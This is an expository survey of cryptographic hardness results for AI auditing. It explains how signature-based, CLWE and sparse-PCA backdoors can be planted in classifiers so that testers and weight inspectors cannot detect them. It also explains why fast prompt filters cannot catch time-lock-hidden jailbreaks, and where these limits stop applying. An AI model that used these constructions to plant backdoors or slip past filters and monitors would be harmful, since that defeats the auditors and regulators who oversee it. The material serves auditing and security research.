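# Which AI auditing tasks are provably hard under cryptographic assumptions

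## What makes an audit provably hard?

In an AI audit, a person or program checks some property of an AI system without having to trust the system's developer. A bank that buys a loan classifier may want to know whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden change that lets whoever planted it control the output on chosen inputs. A regulator may want to know whether two AI agents are passing secret messages, or whether a company has removed someone's data from a model.

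Most work on such checks is empirical. One group publishes a way of hiding something, another publishes a detector, and the cycle repeats. This trial and error reminded the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, formally defines an undetectable backdoor and proves that such backdoors exist if certain mathematical problems are hard. A proof of this kind covers every auditor with limited computing time, including auditors that nobody has designed yet.

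### The auditing game

Cryptographers define security through games, and auditing can be defined the same way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines the game for backdoors as follows. A referee fixes a task and a way of producing honest systems for it. The referee then flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the auditor an honest system or a tampered one. The auditor examines the system and says which it is.

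The auditor's score is its advantage, |2·Pr(correct) − 1|. An auditor that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one that is right three times in four has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. The advantage also measures how much more often the auditor flags tampered systems than honest ones, so an auditor that flags everything scores 0.

Choudhary and colleagues allow the auditor to know how the tampering works. They withhold only the random choices made during the attack, the trigger (the change to an input that activates the backdoor) and the output that the attacker wants. This follows common practice in cryptography. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a lecture for a course at MIT, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) advise planning for an adversary's worst possible strategy while assuming a limit on its computing time. Auditing reverses the usual roles, since the dishonest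 developer holds the secret key and the auditor tries to break the scheme.

Whether an audit is provably hard depends heavily on which models count as honest. Goldwasser and colleagues count a model as honest if a given training algorithm produced it from the data. Choudhary and colleagues work with already-trained networks, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training yields, so they define the honest model as a clean network with a little random noise added to its weights. They prove that, under a condition on how confidently the original network classifies, the noise changes none of its answers, so a sound detector has to pass the noisy network. This argument is reasonable for a detector that must judge by behaviour, but weaker for an auditor who would reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights.

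### What the auditor can see

A black-box auditor can only submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, while a white-box auditor has the model's full description, including all its weights. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that a white-box auditor can make every check a black-box auditor can, and more. A proof that white-box auditors fail therefore also applies to black-box auditors, but a task that is provably hard for black-box auditors might be easy for an auditor who can see the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form of access, in which the auditor sees only statistics such as the model's average error. A customer who compares published benchmark scores has roughly this kind of access.

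For systems that communicate with one another, a different kind of access matters: transcript access, which lets an auditor read the systems' messages but not alter them. The systems could evade this auditor through steganography, which hides one message inside another so that nobody notices it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) counts steganography among the limits of monitoring.

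### How small an advantage has to be

The security parameter n sets how hard the underlying problem is, and limits on an auditor's computing time are defined in terms of n. In a scheme with keys, n is usually the key length. Choudhary and colleagues use the width of the network's layers. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below one over every polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Honest and tampered systems are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage in the game.

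Choudhary and colleagues prove the weaker result that the advantage tends to zero, possibly as slowly as 1/log n. The difference matters to an auditor who sees many models from a supplier that tampers with either all of them or none. With an advantage of ε on each model, the auditor needs roughly 1/ε² models to tell which. That is n² models for ε = 1/n, which may be feasible, but 4ⁿ models for ε = 2⁻ⁿ, which is not.

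Honest and tampered systems can differ greatly and still be computationally indistinguishable, as long as finding the difference takes too long. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random string of n bits into, say, 2n bits. It can output at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings of that length, so an auditor with time to try every starting string could almost always tell its output from a random 2n-bit string. If the generator is secure, an efficient auditor cannot.

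Statistical closeness is a stricter condition than computational indistinguishability. Two distributions are statistically close when their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event, is tiny. Even unlimited computing time then hardly helps to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be hidden in the computational sense, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction that hides them in the statistical sense.

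These definitions concern growth, so they don't give a figure for a network of a given size. For a sense of scale, suppose that a system misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 128-bit value, which the developer chose at random. A tester who tries 10¹² values a second for 10⁹ seconds, a little under 32 years, makes 10²¹ guesses. There are 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that the tester has hit the right one is about 3 in 10¹⁸.

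Goldwasser and colleagues use a check of this sort as an introductory example, in which any given input sets off the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The argument needs no cryptographic assumption, because the tester learns from a failed guess only that one value was wrong. But it applies only to a tester who has to guess, and an auditor with the weights could read the value from the network. Assumptions become necessary when the auditor already has enough information to determine the secret in principle, and only the amount of computation required prevents it.

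### The hard problems and how proofs use them

The assumptions come from a short list.

- A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on average; raising a number to a secret power modulo a large prime is a standard candidate.
- A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can check the signature with a public key and nobody else can forge one.
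- Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret vector s from noisy linear equations modulo an integer q, where each equation gives a random vector a and the value ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q for a small unknown error e.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same kind of problem with equations over bits, where the noise flips some of the answers.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the results for two programs of equal size and equal behaviour, though Choudhary and colleagues still call it impractical.

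Nobody can test every possible auditor, so the proofs work by reduction. They show how to turn an auditor into an algorithm for one of these problems or a similar one. The argument has four steps.

1. Assume that some efficient auditor wins the game with more than a negligible advantage.
2. Take an instance of the hard problem and disguise it as an AI system, so that one answer to the instance makes the system honest and the other makes it tampered.
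3. Hand the system to the auditor and use the verdict to answer the instance.
4. Observe that this procedure efficiently solves a problem that, by assumption, no efficient algorithm solves. If the assumption is true, the auditor cannot exist.

Nearly all the difficulty is in disguising an instance of the hard problem as a network to audit, because whoever builds the disguise does not know the answer to the instance. Choudhary and colleagues start from sparse PCA, the statistical problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors is pure Gaussian noise, with covariance I, or noise with extra variance along a hidden direction v that has few non-zero entries, with covariance I + θvvᵀ. In outline, the reduction scales the vectors and adds them to columns of weights in a clean network. Pure noise produces the noisy but honest network of the game, while vectors with a hidden direction produce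 a layer with the distribution of a backdoored one. An auditor who can tell the two networks apart can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart.

For a network with L tampered layers, the proof swaps the layers one at a time. An auditor with advantage ε over the whole chain must have an advantage of at least ε/L at one of the swaps, which is enough to attack the original problem.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this style of proof "win-win", meaning that either the construction is secure or someone has broken the assumption. A scanner that reliably caught a backdoor whose proof of undetectability rests on LWE would also be an attack on LWE, which would matter to cryptographers regardless of its use in AI.

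### Why NP-hardness and undecidability are not enough

Alongside the cryptographic results, Großmann lists several other discouraging results from complexity theory about checking AI systems. Verifying simple properties of networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) is NP-complete. For programs in a sufficiently expressive language, verifying any non-trivial property is undecidable. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every system hard to verify.

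NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must be right on every input, so an auditing problem can be NP-hard even if an auditor could solve it quickly and correctly on all but a vanishing share of networks. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that worst-case hardness means every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, though these may be very sparse, while average-case hardness means every efficient algorithm fails on a set of inputs that occurs with noticeable probability. Hardness in the auditing game is stronger still, because every efficient auditor must do barely better than a coin flip.

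Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves a worst-case hardness result for backdoors. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a fixed patch of the input forces a chosen output whatever the rest of the input is. When each position can take only finitely many values, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. No procedure making polynomially many calls to an ordinary robustness verifier can therefore always answer correctly, unless that hierarchy collapses. However, the proof uses networks whose weights encode logical formulas, and an auditor may never encounter one. Wurm compares the theorem with that of Goldwasser and colleagues and concludes that neither implies the other.

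Hard cases help a dishonest developer only if the developer can produce one on demand, in reasonable time, and knows its solution. The solution is the key to the backdoor, which the developer can't use without it. A one-way function f meets both requirements, because the developer can pick x at random, publish f(x) and keep x secret.

NP-hardness is not known to provide either. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a long-standing open question whether one-way functions follow from P ≠ NP, and they review proofs that, under standard assumptions, one broad family of reductions cannot show that they do. Even average-case hardness may not imply one-way functions. Russell Impagliazzo's classification of possible worlds, restated in *The Observer World* (2026), includes Pessiland, where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. A developer in Pessiland could generate puzzles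 that defeat the auditor, but would have no general way to generate them together with their solutions.

Oded Regev proved, as Collins and colleagues recount, that an algorithm for average instances of LWE would give a quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. These are approximation problems, and their hardness is a separate assumption from P ≠ NP.

Undecidability is less relevant to auditing. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This holds however long the algorithm may run, but the theorem needs programs that can themselves run without bound. A fixed-size network with fixed-length inputs is finite, so an auditor could in principle run it on every input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same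 distinction, stating that the question is decidable for a fixed finite system, though intractable in the worst case. With 128-bit inputs, the exhaustive check takes 2¹²⁸ runs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not address.

### Every auditor, but not every backdoor

The order of the quantifiers in a hardness theorem determines what an auditor should conclude from it. The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues states that for every training procedure there exists a method of backdooring that every efficient black-box auditor fails to detect. The theorem covers all training procedures and all such auditors, but it claims only that some undetectable method exists, not that every backdoor is undetectable. It therefore doesn't protect a careless attacker, and it is consistent with a scanner having caught every backdoor ever found in practice. That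 record would also not be evidence that the scanner could catch the backdoors in the theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is correct only when read with those quantifiers.

The theorems also assume that the auditor only examines what the developer hands over. They don't cover an auditor who demands evidence of how the developer trained the model, or one who practises mitigation, which means making any backdoor harmless without determining whether one is present.

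Finally, undetectability is a property of a tampering method, not of a single model. For any particular tampered model, there is a trivial, fast auditor that flags that model and passes everything else. It fails in the game because the developer draws fresh keys and noise each time, so the auditor must succeed on tampered models it has never seen. A leaked list of tampered models would help a real auditor a good deal. The proofs exclude only an efficient general test that also works on new models made by the same method.

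## What can testing from the outside miss?

The simplest way for a bank to check a loan classifier is to submit applications and look at the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer can defeat every efficient test of this kind, on any classifier, using very little cryptography. Later theorems set a similar limit on filters, which screen a language model's prompts or answers.

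### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One produces the tampered model and a secret key. The other takes the key and any input, and returns a nearby input on which the model gives a different output. Their black-box theorem assumes only that strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist. Planting the backdoor does not require the training data, so a middleman who handles the finished model could also do it.

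The tampered model uses a stored public key to check whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the output specified in the input. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the clean model. The developer keeps the signing key. If signatures are n bits long, activating the backdoor changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, which must be longer than n + 1 bits.

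The two models therefore differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. If an efficient tester could find such an input with more than negligible probability, anyone could break the signature scheme. They could build the tampered model from the public key, run the tester on it and wait for a query with a valid signature, which would be a forgery. The tester gets the same answers from both models until it makes such a query, so its advantage in telling them apart is at most its chance of forging a signature.

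Measuring accuracy on held-out data fails to detect the backdoor for the same reason. Ordinary loan applications almost never carry valid signatures, because otherwise anyone could forge a signature by drawing applications at random. The backdoored classifier's accuracy therefore differs only negligibly from the clean one's.

This argument holds even if the tester has the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that even someone who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. A secret password stored in the weights would not give this protection. The weights may still expose the backdoor, though, because an auditor could find the circuit that verifies signatures, as Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Lecture 16*. That auditor might be sure that the model contains a hidden check but unable to produce an input that passes it. Backdoors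 that also hide from auditors with the weights need different constructions, and Collins and colleagues note that the 2022 proof based on CLWE, the continuous version of LWE, covers one specific training method.

Robustness tests do not help either. Most classifiers have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they misclassify. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues show why this is expected by applying an inequality of Michel Talagrand to inputs made of d independent random bits. If a classifier errs on even 1% of them, nearly every input lies within a constant multiple of √d bit flips of an error. The signature backdoor works on every input and needs far fewer bit flips, on the order of d^c for any constant c > 0 that the developer chooses. Even if a training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a developer could deliver one in which every input has an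 adversarial example, and no efficient black-box auditor could tell the difference.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about as weak as cryptographic assumptions get. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results from 1989 and 1990 that build strongly unforgeable signatures from any one-way function. The theorem would therefore still hold if an algorithm broke factoring, lattices or any other particular problem, as long as some one-way function remained.

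Signature schemes work on bits, but a neural network accepts any real number as input. Schneier's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* reproduces the abstract of a paper that describes how inputs that are not bits break the natural neural-network versions of block ciphers in linear time. The attack does not carry over directly to the signature backdoor, because a block cipher has a secret key to protect and the backdoor stores only a public one. But a careless developer might build a signature check that some odd real-valued input passes without a signature, and a tester could look for such inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by using the sign of each number as a bit.

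### What a captured trigger gives away

Suppose the bank's fraud team catches several applications that used the backdoor. The second half of the black-box theorem, non-replicability, rules out using them to produce others, but it doesn't rule out learning from them how to recognise others.

The definition of non-replicability compares two people who both have the model but not the backdoor key. The first may also request backdoored versions of polynomially many inputs of their choice. Each then tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the first may not reuse a backdoored input they received. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests raise the chance of success by no more than a negligible amount. The comparison is needed because many classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone might find without help.

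The proof again shows that success would require forging a signature, because a new trigger that works through the backdoor would contain a new signature, which nobody can make without the signing key. The second person could have found anything else the first person finds by putting their own public key into the model and answering the requests themselves. The signatures must be *strongly* unforgeable because an ordinary scheme might let someone turn one valid signature on a message into another on the same message, which would count as a new trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the theorem and the argument for networks.

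Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a developer who sells a "profile-cleaning" service to loan applicants. Non-replicability protects that business because customers cannot work out how to clean anyone else's profile. It also means that blocking the captured triggers leaves all the others working. The CLWE backdoor is replicable because its trigger is the same secret vector added to every input, so one captured pair reveals it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable to an auditor who has the weights.

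Although the construction hides the backdoor from testers, an auditor who extracts the public key from the weights can recognise triggers. Verifying a signature is fast and needs only that key, so the auditor can screen every incoming application and stop the backdoored ones.

### How many tests would be enough?

A tester can also miss a flaw that nobody planted. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested with very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Srivastava uses "trigger" for any input that sets off the bad behaviour, whatever its origin. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and δ of the inputs in actual use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flawed model's average loss is L higher on triggers than on other inputs, where it behaves exactly like a safe model.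 The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use.

A passive tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution. Whatever method of estimation this tester uses, for either the safe model or the flawed one the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests hits a trigger. The tester then has the same evidence about both models, but their losses in use differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both losses. For example, if the tester runs 1,000 tests, triggers appear in one in 10,000 test inputs and in half of all inputs in use, and L = 1, then the true gap between the models' losses is 0.5. The expected error of the estimate is at least 0.11.

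An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers, and could ask for snow. Srivastava therefore considers triggers scattered over all possible inputs by a randomly chosen hash function, so that each new input is a trigger with probability ε no matter what the tester has learned. The lower bound on the error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the numbers above. It no longer depends on the share δ because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The bound shows that choosing inputs cleverly does not help, but the flaw raises the average loss by only 0.0001. Such a flaw matters mainly if a single failure could be catastrophic, which a loss capped at 1 does not capture well.

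Srivastava also calculates how many random tests it takes to find a trigger. At a trigger rate of ε, the expected number is 1/ε, and ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to hit at least one trigger with probability 1 − η. For a trigger rate of one in 1,000, 2,996 tests are enough for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

These bounds need no cryptography and hold even against testers with unlimited computing power. Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption for the worst combination, in which triggers are almost absent from the tests but present in every input during use. It assumes a one-way function f with a trapdoor, a secret that makes f easy to invert. Inputs are pairs (x, π), and a pair is a trigger if f(π) = x. A random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone with the trapdoor can find a matching π for any x. An efficient tester then has only a negligible advantage,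 provided the tester cannot compute f. A tester who could compute f could make a trigger by choosing any π and setting x = f(π).

This condition makes the result much weaker than the signature theorem, which holds even if the tester knows the public key. It also makes the cryptography mostly unnecessary. If f can stay hidden in the model, so can a random n-bit string r, and the developer could make (x, π) a trigger whenever π equals x with the bits marked by r flipped. A tester who makes m guesses then finds a trigger with probability at most m/2ⁿ, and this bound needs no cryptographic assumption. This version also avoids a gap in the published proof. One-wayness guarantees that f is hard to invert at random points, but the tester may choose the point. Under RSA, a standard candidate for f, the number 1 maps to itself whatever the key, so the pair (1, 1) is always a trigger.

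The paper also gives a sample count for auditors who can look inside the model. They use a probe, a test of the model's internal state that guesses for each input whether the trigger condition holds. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one γ = 0. To estimate the loss in use to within τ, with a failure probability of at most η, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

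(18/(γ²τ²)) · ln(12/η)

samples from actual use and as many from the test distribution. A probe with γ = 0.8, a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5% give about 15,400 of each. This count needs no cryptography either.

This approach does need samples from actual use, and an auditor who has those and can score the model's behaviour on them may not need the probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, averaging the scores of 185 such samples achieves the same margin and failure probability. The guarantee therefore comes mostly from having samples of actual use. The formula is also too optimistic when triggers are rare in testing, because its proof treats the average loss on the inputs flagged by the probe as if every sample contributed to it. Measuring the probe's sensitivity also requires known triggers, which an auditor looking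 for an unknown backdoor does not have.

Srivastava's lower bounds apply to the worst models that fit the definitions, and Srivastava does not argue that ordinary training produces such models. The passive bound gives the bank a practical reason to test on inputs that resemble the real ones. Doing so helps with problems like snow, but not against a developer who holds a signing key.

### Filters that are faster than the model

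A prompt filter has a narrower job than a tester. It checks one prompt at a time, usually while the user waits, and either blocks it or passes it to the language model. Companies commonly filter prompts with a smaller model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, because this is cheaper than retraining the main model whenever someone finds a new way to bypass its safeguards.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on such filters, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its maker can produce quickly but that takes anyone else a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many processors in parallel. In the standard example, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver has to square a number t times in a row modulo the product of two large primes. Whoever picked the primes has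 a shortcut, but nobody knows how others could avoid doing the squarings one after another.

The theorem starts from any language model M that takes about t steps for each token (a word or piece of a word), and from any source of ordinary prompts with enough variety. It asserts that an altered model M′ and a source of harmful prompts exist with three properties:

1. M′ responds to these prompts almost exactly as M would respond if someone stated the harmful requests openly.
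2. M′ behaves just like M on ordinary prompts, except with a probability that shrinks polynomially in the security parameter.
3. No filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^c, for some constant c between 0 and 1, can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones with more than a polynomially small advantage.

A filter could stop all the harmful prompts by rejecting everything, so the theorem considers only filters that let ordinary prompts through.

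M′ is in effect a backdoored version of M. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) notes, in a remark on the quantifiers, that the proof builds a new malicious model around M and does not show that any model already in use is vulnerable. The theorem thus applies to an auditor who puts a filter in front of a model from an untrusted developer. A company filtering prompts for a model it trained honestly may face similar problems in practice, but the proof does not cover that case.

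The speed gap in the third property is also large. The proof gives no value for c, but if c were 1/2 and the model took 10¹² steps per token, the theorem would concern filters limited to roughly a million steps. A filter that always gets a tenth of the model's running time falls outside the theorem, since t/10 eventually exceeds t^c for every c below 1. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states the result more boldly, saying that jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) will always exist if safety gets fewer computational resources than capability. The theorem supports that claim when the gap is large enough and the model is built for the purpose.

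The bound on the filter's advantage is polynomially small, which is weaker than the negligible bound in the signature theorem. An advantage this small is almost useless to a filter that checks each prompt separately. But the proof does not rule out a monitor that tracks one user over a very large, though still polynomial, number of prompts and gradually accumulates strong evidence that something is wrong.

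The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has publicised a different kind of impossibility proof, which it says extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive adversarial prompt. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. Updating would not overcome the theorem of Ball and colleagues, because a single M′ defeats every sufficiently fast filter, including any the auditor designs later. To escape this result, a filter would need more time or a different kind of access.

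### Would more computing power or the weights help?

Gluch and colleagues explain that the limit on the filter concerns its depth, meaning the number of steps it has to carry out one after another. Adding processors would not be enough to overcome this limit, because no amount of parallel hardware speeds up a chain of squarings. A live filter has little time to work through the chain, since users are waiting. A monitor that reviews stored conversations overnight could spend as long on each prompt as the model did, so the theorem does not apply to it, but by then the user has the answer.

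Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety, and that black-box access to the model is not enough. Even with a copy of M′ and its weights, a fast filter still cannot finish the long computation before its deadline. But an auditor with the weights could examine M′ before deployment and ask why it performs a long computation unrelated to language. A monitor that reads the model's internal state as it runs could also find the result of the computation without repeating it, if the auditor knows where to look.

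Two further theorems in the paper cover filters at least as strong as the model. They allow the filter any polynomial running time, but assume more cooperation between the model and whoever writes the harmful prompts. In one version the two share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. (For a single harmful prompt and a long enough shared secret, it needs no assumption at all.) In the other, the model has a public key that everyone, including the filter, knows, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption. The filter fails because it lacks the secret key, and more computing time within any polynomial limit doesn't help. Access to the weights could help a lot, because the model has to contain the secret key in order to use it. An auditor who found the key there could read the harmful prompts as easily as the model does.

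Without shared or public keys, the question is still open for a filter that can run for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues consider this case uninteresting because people could use a trusted filter of equal power instead of the untrusted model, and would have to align an untrusted filter first. Gluch and colleagues add that inputs designed to fool a filter might work even on one as powerful as the model. The paper makes the same argument against a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use "Scientist AIs", systems that explain the world but do not pursue goals, as guardrails for more capable agents. A guardrail weaker than the agent would miss some harmful prompts, and one as capable as the agent would make the agent unnecessary.

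This argument depends on equating running time with ability. The theorem limits only the number of steps a filter may take, and a filter can take many steps while following a simple procedure that people can inspect. Such a program could not replace a language model. Likewise, a system that only predicts and explains might use as much computing time as an agent without being able to do the agent's job. The drawback of a slow filter is delay and expense, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

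The theorem is also stated informally on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, but its formal proof relies on the security of the 1996 construction, which a large quantum computer would break by factoring the modulus. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from a version of LWE, which may resist quantum attack. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles, because the puzzles must look random as well as take a long time to solve.

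### When harm is hard to recognise

An output filter receives the model's answer as well as the prompt, so it has more information to work with. Ball and colleagues observe that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

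A function called the harmfulness oracle represents harm by assigning every answer a level of harm. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it while running, though both may have seen examples of its ratings during training. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for every model M there are a model M′ of similar speed and an oracle that rates the answers of M′ as harmful, such that no efficient filter can tell those answers from the answers of M. This time the filter may run longer than the model by any polynomial factor.

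The theorem can cover such strong filters because harm can be defined to suit the proof. The definition used is an oracle whose ratings would take exponentially longer to work out directly than the model takes to write an answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in notation that makes this choice easy to see. In that notation, the proof starts with one system and harm criterion and constructs a different system and a different criterion.

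How much the result matters therefore depends on whether real harms are like that oracle. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of the oracle as nature's verdict on an action, and infer that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. That may be true of an economic policy or a new organism, but it is less plausible for the rules that companies give their human reviewers, who must be able to apply them to an answer in a reasonable time. If a program can check such a rule efficiently, it can serve as an output filter for that rule, and the theorem does not apply.

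## Does access to the weights make a backdoor detectable?

No efficient test that only queries the model can detect the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, but an auditor who has the weights can look for the circuit that checks signatures. A backdoor escapes this inspection only if its weights could plausibly have come from honest training. The proofs that such backdoors exist all depend on randomness in the honest training procedure. If that procedure involved no random choices, an auditor with the same data could repeat it and compare the results. In practice, developers start from random numbers, and a dishonest developer can substitute numbers that only look random.

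### Random weights with a hidden pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind for random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m neurons. For each neuron, the developer draws a vector gᵢ of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1, and then leaves both fixed. Training chooses only the output weights wᵢ. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

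Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

To plant the backdoor, the developer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ lies extremely close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 7.5. The developer leaves the training data and the training of the output weights unchanged.

Adding s to an input activates the backdoor by shifting the argument of every cosine by an odd multiple of π, up to a tiny error. Every neuron's output changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classification flips. The proof assumes that the network never classifies an input by an extremely thin margin, because the tiny errors could otherwise decide the outcome.

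The vectors gᵢ form a cloud of points in d dimensions, which is round and unstructured if the network is honest. In a backdoored network, the points lie in thin parallel sheets perpendicular to s, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If d were 2, a plot of the points would show stripes, but when d is large, the sheets are visible only if the points are projected onto a direction very close to s.

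If s has 100 non-zero entries, its length in this construction is 20 and the sheets are 1/20 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An auditor who measured the variance along s would get almost exactly 1, just as in an honest network. If the auditor guesses a vector of the right length that is a little under 3 degrees away from s, projecting the points onto it adds random noise about as large as the gap between neighbouring sheets, which blurs the pattern almost completely. The remaining signal is about e^(−2π²), or 3 in a billion, and the auditor would need on the order of 10¹⁷ neurons to detect it. Most guesses are far worse than this one, so an auditor searching for s gets no sign of progress until a guess is nearly right.

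Spectral methods, which look for directions with unusual variance, fail for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite proofs that a broader family of methods, which use only averages over the points, needs more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. Those proofs don't rely on a cryptographic assumption, but they also don't cover algorithms that work in other ways.

To cover every efficient auditor, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that CLWE is hard. The CLWE problem presents pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether the numbers z are independent and random or satisfy

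z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e mod 1

for a secret unit vector u, a known scale γ and small random errors e. If they satisfy the equation, the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2 form exactly the sheets that the backdoor needs, with s = γu. To keep the trigger small, the developer hides the pattern in k randomly chosen coordinates and fills the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The trigger then changes only k entries of the input, where k can be d^c for any constant c > 0. The difficulty of finding s depends on k, so a real attacker would need many more than the 100 non-zero entries in the example.

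Anyone given a batch of vectors, either pure noise or arranged in sheets, can use them as the hidden layer and train the output weights as usual. The resulting network is honest if the vectors are noise and backdoored if they are arranged in sheets. An auditor who can distinguish the two networks can therefore distinguish the two kinds of vectors, which is the CLWE problem. An efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice.

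Every efficient auditor therefore has only a negligible advantage, even with all the weights and the training data. An auditor with unlimited time could still find s, because a polynomial number of vectors is enough to determine it. The result also holds when a client makes the developer prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, unless that proof also covers how the developer drew the random numbers.

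### Extra variance in a hidden direction

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks in which each hidden neuron outputs ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩). The network outputs "yes" if the average of these values exceeds a threshold. An honest developer draws the gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from the distribution in the sparse PCA problem, with covariance I + θvvᵀ, where v is a secret unit vector with few non-zero entries.

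The trigger adds λv to the input. On an ordinary input of length 1, the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ have a standard deviation of about 1. On a triggered input, their standard deviation is about √(1 + λ²(1 + θ)). The average output of the neurons grows in proportion to this standard deviation and crosses the threshold. This backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes".

Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed that sparse PCA is hard if planted clique is hard. Planted clique is the task of telling a random graph on n vertices from one in which someone has secretly connected every pair within a group of far fewer than √n vertices.

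The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from CLWE. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible. For example, an auditor can add up the squares of all the weights. The hidden direction adds about mθ to this sum, which has a standard deviation of about √(2md) in an honest network. If the network has as many neurons as inputs and θ is 0.1, this test gives an advantage of about 0.03. That is nearly useless on one model, but an auditor who saw a thousand or so models from the same supplier could probably tell whether the supplier tampers with them.

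### What this does to robustness certificates

A robustness certificate guarantees that changing an input by less than a given amount will not alter its classification. Black-box tests cannot provide this guarantee for a model from an untrusted developer, but a program that issues certificates could also analyse the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to such programs too.

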